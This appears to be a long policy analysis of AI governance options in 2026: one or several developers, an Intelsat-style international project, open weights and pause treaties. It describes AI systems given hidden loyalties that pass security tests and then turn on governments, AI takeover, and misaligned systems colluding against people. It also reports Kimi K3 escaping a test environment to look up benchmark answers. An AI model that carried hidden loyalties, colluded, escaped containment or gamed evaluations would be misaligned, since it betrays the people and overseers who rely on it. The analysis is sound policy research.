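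A national AI project of the kind most advocates propose would probably speed AI up. Berg and Ho's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that such a project could bring the growth of training compute forward by two years. Anyone who supports a national project because they want slower AI would therefore have to ask for a different kind.

Public ownership would not necessarily reduce the number of developers, because a government can own shares in several competing companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump and Senator Sanders both showed interest in partial ownership in June. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. That would still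 leave two developers, plus Google and any others.

A single Western project would be the only frontier developer in the United States and allied countries. Governments could create it by merging the existing companies or by closing all but the leader. It could be a state agency, or a private company under close government supervision.

### An international project modelled on Intelsat

The research group Forethought has worked out an unusually detailed international design. The design is based on the structure of Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built the first global communications satellite network.

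Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that Intelsat's founders signed interim agreements in 1964. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5%, so it needed some European support. Intelsat reached every continent by 1969. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%.

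Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. It leaves out Taiwan because doing so might make China more willing to join later.

| Shareholder | Share of the project |
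|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that follow the project's rules | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Countries vote in proportion to their shares, while companies and individuals get no vote. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which aims to give it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

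This rule gives allies less power than it seems to. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes (67.5%), just over two-thirds. The only check on it would then be the requirement for the founders' separate approval, which the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves out.

The project would hire one or more companies to develop AI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, they would need the project's approval for any run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and would need to accept checks that the resulting model could not do much AI research. Non-member countries that also agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to the project's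 models and a share of its profits. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

The project would do half of its computing in the United States. To stop the American government from taking over, leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

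Forethought expects the larger training runs to bring advanced AI sooner, but thinks being able to stop and start development is worth it. The design's author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to align AI. A narrower version in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would centralise only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI research, if developers can separate them from useful ones.

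### A monopoly on training only

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, suggests letting a single project train and safety-test models while private companies do everything else. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. It might also be banned from lobbying, advertising and investing in the media.

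Customers could still choose among suppliers, and Western developers would not race each other to train the strongest model. But the project would still have that model before anyone else and could use it to build the next one. So the design does more to limit how the project earns money than what it could do in secret.

### Hadshar and Davidson on racing

Hadshar and Davidson give the most careful comparison of one Western project with several. They expect one project to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside it might compete with one another and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also give companies a reason to publish safety research.

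They find the effect on the race with China harder to predict. Pooling the companies' compute could speed up the United States, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. China might respond by centralising too, or by trying to delay the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan.

Moving faster could reduce racing if it gave the United States a longer lead that it could use later. Suppose the United States needs 24 months to reach superintelligence and China needs 36, so the lead is 12 months. If centralising cuts the American time by a quarter and China's time stays the same, the lead grows to 18 months. If China also cuts its time by a quarter, the two countries need 18 and 27 months, and the lead shrinks to nine. Both would then reach superintelligence earlier, with less time for safety work beforehand.

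Even a longer lead is useful only if leaders are willing to use the extra time to pause. A government that has justified a national project as a way to beat China may find it politically difficult to pause when pausing matters most.

### Hadshar and Davidson on security

A single project would have fewer systems to secure, more money to secure them, and probably the government's help. Suppose each developer has an independent 10% chance of having its model weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is then 10% with one developer, 27% with three and 65% with ten. The least secure of ten developers could also be much easier to steal from than the average one.

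But a single project would be a more tempting target. In this example, it would be worse than three developers if the extra attacks raised its chance of a theft above 27%. It might also have more to defend. If a government replaced three companies of 1,000 employees each with a crash programme of 6,000, spies would have twice as many people to bribe.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising AI development would protect models more from less capable thieves than from China, which is highly skilled and would have the strongest motive to steal them. They also think the US government could provide or require strong security at several companies, in which case security would not be a reason to merge them. They acknowledge that if the government can protect only one developer, security becomes one of the best arguments for having only one.

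### Hadshar and Davidson on power, and their verdict

Centralising AI development in one project would concentrate power. The project would control more resources, and no rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can supervise one project more closely than five.

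Their strongest conclusion is that nobody should be confident either way. Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They doubt it would much reduce the risk of an AI takeover, since they expect China to speed up and think regulators could restrain racing among Western companies.

The second assumption looks weaker after September 2026, when President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. But his administration would also have run any national project set up that month, and an administration unwilling to regulate companies might not run its own project cautiously either.

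They put the chance that misaligned AI takes over at below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. Someone whose estimate is closer to Irving's 50% could accept all their reasoning about power and still prefer one project, if she thought it would make loss of control much less likely.

Some supporters say that concentration is inevitable, so people should design a good project now. Hadshar and Davidson disagree, arguing that although rising training costs favour fewer developers, a second developer can still make a profit if revenue is more than twice the cost of training. To stop the leading developer from pulling too far ahead, governments could require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much compute as its best one. Governments could also get involved by contracting with several companies, as they do when buying weapons.

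### Ruling without other people's cooperation

Even a dictator needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to enforce them and workers have to keep the economy going. Coups often fail because too many of these people refuse.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how advanced AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could build a hidden loyalty to themselves into its systems, so that military robots passed every security test and then turned on the government that had bought them. Or a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use their advantage in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power until nobody could resist them.

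A single project would make each of these easier. Outsiders would have no equally capable AI to help them detect a hidden loyalty or defend themselves. If the project also supplied AI to the army and the civil service, one hidden instruction could affect both.

People could lose their influence even if no one plots to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served people largely because they needed people to take part. A government that raises its money from AI companies instead of wages has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or educated. This could happen with ten developers as well as with one, so spreading AI among many companies would not be enough to prevent it.

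### From AI project to world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build advanced AI might come to govern the world without setting out to. The project's board would decide what the AI should aim for and whose instructions it should obey. If recursive self-improvement then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control systems far more capable than anyone else's. It might use them to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop rivals from catching up. Everyone else would then have only as much power as the board chose to give them.

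The case for one or a few developers depends on how fast AI improves and how much a developer needs from outsiders. If rivals catch up within months, or if progress requires new chip factories, the developer's board will still have to bargain.

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. A national project has no such authority above it. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but these are dangerous ways to restrain a government. Forethought therefore prefers a coalition of democracies under rules that expire on a fixed date.

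*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026, by the pseudonymous nonplus) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government, while routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%.

These are largely gut estimates, as nonplus admits, but the routes are useful for comparing designs. The two with the highest estimates are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who allies with a leading AI company. A US national project might make the first less likely, but it would bring together the two parties needed for the second.

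### Comparing dictatorship with extinction

Whether a single project is worth the danger depends partly on how bad a permanent dictatorship would be. Suppose that going from three developers to one lowers the chance of extinction only from 7% to 5%, because the three share most of their faults, but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 4% to 10%. The risk of extinction falls by two percentage points and the risk of dictatorship rises by six, so having one developer is worthwhile only if a dictatorship is less than a third as bad as extinction.

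A person-affecting view may favour the single project, because most people would rather live under a dictator than die. On an impersonal view, a regime that lasted for millions of years could waste nearly as much of the future as extinction would.

The choice would be easier if one project prevented far more extinction risk, as it does in Gan's race model. But in that model a common rule for three companies works just as well, without giving one project all the control. Supporters of a single project therefore have to explain why three companies could not be made to follow the same rule.

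### A single point of failure

A single project has no backup if it makes a mistake. Its staff would probably use one main alignment method, and a flaw in that method would affect every system they built. If there were several developers, they might use different methods, and the aligned systems might help contain a faulty one.

Suppose again that each developer has an independent 5% chance of a fatal fault, which here means building a system that tries to take over. With three developers, the chance of at least one faulty system is about 14%, but in nearly all those cases at least one other system is sound. If sound systems can contain faulty ones more than 65% of the time, three developers are safer than one. Ten developers are safer than one only if containment works more than about 88% of the time.

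People disagree about concentration largely because they disagree about this containment rate. Those who think attack is easier than defence expect it to be low and want as few developers as possible. Others expect that one responsible developer with a sound system could expose faults in other systems and show their developers how to fix them. The rate may be low because, as Cotra argues, developers are likely to train their AI systems in similar ways, and several misaligned systems may cooperate against people instead of checking one another.

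Dependence on one supplier could also make it harder to stop a dangerous system. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all used AI from the same project, switching it off would harm all of them at once. CNAS warns that a provider in this position could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power over it. With three suppliers, a government could suspend one while its customers moved to the others, unless all three had the same fault.

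Public trust would also depend on one institution. Lawfare points to nuclear power, which caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost the public's confidence, partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons. A secretive, military-style project might make the public distrust AI too. People who want slower AI development may not mind if distrust keeps customers away, but the project would also need the public to believe its safety tests.

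### Divided control, audits and limits

The usual reply is that governments could design a single project so that nobody can misuse it, for example by dividing control. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the US president, who can order a nuclear attack alone. Most Americans are uncomfortable with that policy, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. An AI project could likewise require several officials or governments to approve each new training run or deployment.

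Audits could make abuse harder to hide. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes adding internal auditors to ordinary government oversight and having one team estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage while other people manage it. It also calls for advance plans for an attempted takeover from within. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that auditors test systems for hidden loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, which is possible only if several exist.

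Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it, and they have seen no safeguards that they consider nearly strong enough. A company that treats its customers badly can lose them to a rival even if no one enforces a rule. In a single project, customers' protection would depend on a policy that the project's leaders could later abandon.

Physical controls address this better than promises do, because they can be in place before the project becomes powerful. A kill switch in London could stop a data centre in Texas even if the American government had changed its mind. But it would not help if someone had already copied the weights to other computers, which the people who run a model may be able to do once it has been decrypted. Forethought also thinks the United States might refuse to let other countries hold the switches. It suggests instead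 that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

Intelsat offers limited reassurance about promises to share power later. The United States accepted a smaller share in 1973, but its lead in satellites had not enabled it to ignore its partners. A country that controlled superintelligence might be able to ignore its partners by the time the interim rules expired. The strongest safeguards therefore work while the members still need one another's chips, money and researchers.

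### One, three and ten developers

The table assumes that governments have some ability to regulate but no common rule on pace.

| | One developer | Three developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing at home | Little, apart from rival teams | Strong | Strong |
| Racing with China | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall |
| Theft of a model | Best defences, most attacks | The state might protect all three | The weakest developer is an easy target |
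| Lead to spend on safety | The whole lead over China | The gap to the next company | Often very short |
| Supervision | One place, perhaps run by its own supervisor | A few places to compare | Many places |
| Seizure of power | Easiest | Harder, but one company could join with a head of government | Hardest, unless one pulls far ahead |
| Fallback if one fails | None | Two others | Nine others |

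Going from ten developers to three would bring much of the gain in security and supervision while leaving rivals that could expose or resist an abuse of power. It would do little to reduce racing unless the three also followed a common rule. Going from three to one would end domestic racing without such a rule, but would remove the last independent check. The case for a single developer is therefore strongest for someone who thinks governments cannot regulate three companies but can control one extremely powerful project.

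### Comparing an ideal project with a messy market

People often compare the best version of the policy they favour with a realistic version of the other. A supporter of concentration may compare a careful, accountable project that has a long lead with the rushed competition of 2026. An opponent may compare well-regulated companies that check one another with a secret project under a would-be dictator. Both comparisons mostly reflect the difference between good and bad government, which Hadshar and Davidson think matters much more than whether there is one project or several.

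Suppose these are the chances of any permanent disaster, whether extinction or dictatorship:

| | Governed well | Governed badly |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 5% | 25% |
| Three companies | 8% | 20% |

The supporter compares a 5% risk from one project with a 20% risk from three companies and concludes that concentration removes three-quarters of the risk. The opponent compares a 25% risk from one project with an 8% risk from three companies and concludes that concentration triples it. If the same government would either run the project or regulate the companies, and would be about equally competent at both, the fair comparisons are 5% with 8% for a competent government and 25% with 20% for an incompetent one.

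With these figures, one project is safer only if the chance of good government is above 62.5%. The safety of a single project depends more on whether government is good, so anyone proposing one should specify who would run it and what would happen if the next election brought in someone worse.

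## Deciding whether the most capable models should be open to all

Even if only a few companies train frontier models, any of them could publish its model's weights, and anyone could then download them. Governments therefore have to make separate decisions about open weights and the number of developers.

### What publishing the weights changes

Customers of a closed model send their requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Someone who downloads an open model's weights can run the model on their own or rented machines, study how it works, train it further and remove its safeguards. The news site Forkast notes that removing the safeguards takes little time. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive.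 Running a model that large takes much more expensive hardware, but people can do it on computers cut off from the internet, where nobody can monitor them.

Publishing weights also makes a faulty model harder to control. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in August, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. If a closed model does this, its developer can correct it or switch it off, but nobody can do that to every copy of an open model.

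### The case for giving everyone access

Supporters of open weights expect wide access to help defenders more than attackers, because far more people want to protect computers and lives than to destroy them. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

Outside researchers can also make the models themselves safer. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) suggests that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on it. Outsiders may correct that bias, and they have less to gain from making the model more powerful.

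Wide access also makes it harder for a few people to use AI to rule everyone else. When Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, he said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

Some people need a model they can own. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Neither use requires the most capable models, so restricting only those models' weights would not affect either one.

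Vitalik Buterin, who advocates defensive acceleration, supports wide access mainly to technologies that protect people. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, he says the "d" in his term "d/acc" could also stand for "decentralized" or "differential". A frontier model is hard to classify as protective, because the same weights can help one person repair a flaw and another exploit it. ChainCatcher (2025) reports that in *d/acc: one year later*, besides defensive technology, Buterin proposed legal liability for AI's users, deployers and developers, and a "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%. People would still have their copies of open models during a pause, but few could run the largest ones.

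The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also oppose keeping AI in few hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should deal with catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whoever has AI. Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), lists four kinds of resilience: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and policy skills that defence requires, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps that make sense if AI stays under human control.

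*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. A single leak can defeat a policy that depends on keeping one model secret.

But Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. Someone could accept their forecast and still want protection in case AI turns out much more dangerous than they expect. They also acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because it is easier to justify rules for AI companies than for society at large. If developers publish a dangerous model before anyone has built defences against it, people will be unprotected.

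### When one attacker is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because physicists elsewhere would discover it too. Some people would then destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. Bostrom considers it lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

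Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, so the hypothesis covers catastrophes well short of extinction.

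The more damage a single attack can do, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. Suppose five moderately skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Terrorists might destroy some cities, but most cities would probably survive. If such a group could instead use the year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

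He thinks that general protection against such technologies would require real-time surveillance of people everywhere. This is a problem for anyone who supports open weights because they fear concentrated power. If open models made mass killing easy, governments would have a strong reason to watch everyone, whereas restricting the models beforehand would mean watching a few companies.

Openness could also leave developers less time for safety work. In his 2017 paper, Bostrom supposes that making a finished AI controllable takes another six months. If rivals can build on the same published methods, a leading developer that spends those six months on safety may be overtaken by a less careful one. In Gan's race model, openness has the opposite effect, because developers who publish every finding immediately have no lead to race for. But that model only includes developers who don't want to cause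 harm, and open weights would also reach people who do.

### The balance between attack and defence

Whether wide access makes people safer depends on how many more attackers it creates and how much it lowers each attacker's chance of success. Suppose N groups have a dangerous capability, a fraction q of them would try to use it for mass killing, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. The chance of at least one success is then

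1 − (1 − qs)ᴺ.

If one group in 100,000 would try, the formula gives these results:

| Groups with the capability | Attempts succeed 10% of the time | Attempts succeed 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1% |

These inputs are invented, but they show how much defence has to achieve. Widening access from a thousand groups to a million creates a thousand times as many attackers. To keep the risk from rising, it would also have to make each attack about a thousand times less likely to succeed.

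Society can tolerate software attacks more easily, because most of them harm a limited number of organisations and defenders can then fix the flaw. Suppose criminals make 100 attacks a year when models are closed, and 20% succeed. When models are open, they make 200, but only 5% succeed because more firms can check their own code. Successful attacks fall from 20 to 10, so openness is worthwhile. If each success instead released a pathogen that killed billions, the same reduction would save almost nobody.

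Even in software, a fix protects people only once they install it, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

Protecting people from a new pathogen takes much longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast. Governments can also make pathogens harder to produce. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting people buy their own synthesis machines. This could stop an attacker who already had an open model, although it relies on the kind of chokepoint that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

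### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the time between the release of an open model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which compares models over time.

| Open model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
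| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag then grows until a better open model appears. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. The lag also depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. AI companies may also have better models they have not released.

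Open models can be further behind in dangerous skills than in general ability. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading US models at hacking (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). On average, it reached step 17 of a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading US models reached step 28.5 (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). The institutes still judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping.

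### Why a short lag limits confinement

Suppose a company discovers that its newest model could help people make a pathogen, and keeps the weights closed. If open models continue to trail closed ones by three or four months, the company can keep the capability from everyone else for roughly that long. Keeping it from them for longer would require a rule covering every developer in every country that could publish a comparable model.

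A US ban on publishing weights would not lengthen the current lag, because the best open model is Chinese. If Chinese developers alone stopped publishing, the lag for new releases would depend on American developers, whose best open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. China has proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware, according to InternetUA, which suggests that China also sees some danger in letting AI capabilities spread.

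Closed developers may also be able to lengthen the lag by not releasing some models, which would make those models harder for rivals to copy. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of secret, large-scale training on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If he is right, open models catch up partly because their developers can train on the outputs of closed ones.

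The short lag supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about nonproliferation but also makes resilience harder to achieve. Defenders have only a few months to prepare for each new capability before it becomes available to everyone.

### Delays, early access for defenders and removing knowledge

A developer can release a model through its own apps first and publish the weights later. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available in its apps on 23 October 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. During such a delay, the developer can watch for misuse while it can still withdraw the model, and outsiders can test it. Twelve days leaves little time for either. A longer delay would help only until another developer published an equally capable model.

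The developer could also give defenders access first. Suppose software companies need 30 days to use the new model to find and fix flaws in their software, and users need another 60 days to install the updates. If an equally capable open model appears after 64 days, some users remain exposed for 26 days. If it appears after 93 days, everyone has updated in time. But if defenders need eleven months to produce a vaccine, a lead of 93 days leaves people exposed for about eight months.

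Removing dangerous knowledge before release is the option Moonshot tried with K3.1 Pro. It took material related to cyberattacks out of the training data and the practice environments. Constantin gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
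| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

Without the removals, the new model would have improved on K3 by 57 percentage points, and the removals prevented about a sixth of that improvement. So much of the hacking ability may have remained because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Detailed knowledge of pathogens might be easier to leave out, but a model that reasons well about biology could work out some of what was missing.

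Moonshot says it did not want to push open models' hacking abilities beyond their existing limit. By its own test it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher. But if every developer aims only to stay within the limit set by existing open models, the least cautious developer sets that limit for all of them.

K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so the rise from 33.3% to 81% came from further work on a model whose weights were already public. Another company with enough compute could have tried the same. People can also train a model on the material its developer removed. Anyone deciding whether to publish weights should therefore consider what others could train the model to do, as well as what it can do at release.

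Bostrom suggests that developers could publish freely while AI is far from dangerous and stop when it gets close. But a developer who can stop publishing has not really committed itself to sharing advanced AI with everyone. He finds publishing safety techniques much less problematic, and developers can often do that without releasing their weights.

### Arguing from today's models to deadly ones

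Supporters of open weights may point out that people have been downloading capable models for years without causing a catastrophe. This is evidence that those models were safe enough to publish. It isn't good evidence about the safety of a model that could guide five people through making a deadly pathogen, unless the earlier models could have done that too.

An opponent makes the reverse mistake by treating Kimi K3.1 Pro as if it were already that model. The tests by Moonshot and the two government institutes measured hacking. The results give small companies with poor security good reason to worry, but they are not evidence that the Kimi models could help anyone kill billions of people. Someone who wants to keep these weights closed because of pathogens needs a test of how much more the models help an attacker in biology than existing models and textbooks do.

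When such a test gives an unclear result, it matters that a developer cannot take back a deadly model after publishing it. If the developer instead keeps a safe model closed, it can still publish that model later, though people will have missed some months of its benefits.

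## Choosing a way to slow every developer

A company that slows down alone may let a rival overtake it. The main proposals for slowing AI therefore try to cover every frontier developer, but they differ in what they limit, who enforces the limit and when it ends.

### A treaty that halts frontier training

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models.

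Better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same compute, so the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Work on specialised AI, such as self-driving cars, could continue. The researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, few enough that governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

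The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces the treaty, through a council that other powerful countries could join. Members would pressure countries that refused to take part, first with export controls and sanctions, and could later disrupt their AI projects. The researchers suggest keeping the limits, possibly for decades, until alignment research has a record of success over several years, experts agree that its methods work, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully.

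The researchers acknowledge that under the treaty the world would forgo useful AI, industry and investors would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might learn secrets. Governments could also use the monitoring to oppress people. The researchers think the present course is worse in this respect, because whoever first built an aligned superintelligence could gain unrivalled power.

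The treaty may already be partly out of date. The researchers wanted AI development to stop before anyone trained AI that could do much of the work of AI research, and warned that governments would otherwise need more invasive controls on how people run models. METR's estimate that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up suggests a treaty signed now would need some of those controls.

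### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a more gradual deal called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

The deal begins with an emergency stop in which each country declares its computing facilities and the whole world stops new training runs while governments negotiate, according to the plan's *Executive summary*. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the plan, told Axios (*First look*) that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

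Plan A therefore treats research in almost the opposite way to the draft treaty. Publishing research would let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, which should make it harder for any one company to seize power. The plan still tries to slow improvements in algorithms, so that most progress comes from larger training runs, which inspectors can count.

Under the plan, governments would enforce the deal with inspections and a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. Each side would keep its newest data centres where the other could destroy them, so a country that broke the deal would lose the computers it needed to win a race.

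*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates a 10% chance that a secret project would build AI better than top experts before 2040 without anyone noticing, and about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or becomes badly degraded by then. By these estimates, the plan is much more likely to fail because governments abandon or weaken it than because someone cheats successfully.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how governments would see what everyone is doing but not how they would decide what to allow. *Total research transparency would be nice* treats transparency as the main way to settle the rules. Shared evidence would help, but two governments can read the same research and still disagree about whether it is safe to restart development.

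### Amodei's evaluators and speed limits

Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026. The first is for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The other two are the agreements mentioned earlier, among companies in democracies and with authoritarian governments. Some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. The steps don't have to happen in that order, and Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

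His November essay proposes five principles for a law, described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government could then block a model's release, internal use or training. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and another rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes that rule as a set of capability thresholds that would stop any model whose safety had not kept up.

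The speed limit could be a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has voluntarily begun with 14 days. Safety researchers could use the new model during the wait.

A wait delays the next model by less than its own length, because capability researchers can still work with the old model. Suppose the new model would make them twice as fast. In a 14-day wait they would do work that takes seven days with the new model, so the next model would arrive only seven days later. A 90-day wait would delay it by 45 days, provided the next model takes longer than that to build. If the new model made researchers only 10% faster, the 14-day wait would delay the next model by little more than a day. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is speeding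 up research quickly, which is the situation Amodei fears.

A waiting period ends after a fixed time, whereas a threshold stops a model until its safety improves. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, the CEO, calls this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he describes these voluntary steps as experiments, so the company could drop them if its rivals did not follow.

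### Asking only for the means to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not propose a limit. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta AI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, similarly recommends that the government use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

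Someone can support building the tools to slow AI development now without believing that it should slow down now, because the tools take time to build. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. If they begin only after a frightening accident, they will have to act before they can check one another's compliance. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects that politicians without a better option would then use blunt measures, such as shutting down a company or banning new models.

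### How inspectors could check compliance

Most plans for verification start with compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the computers needed for frontier training are physically large and easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

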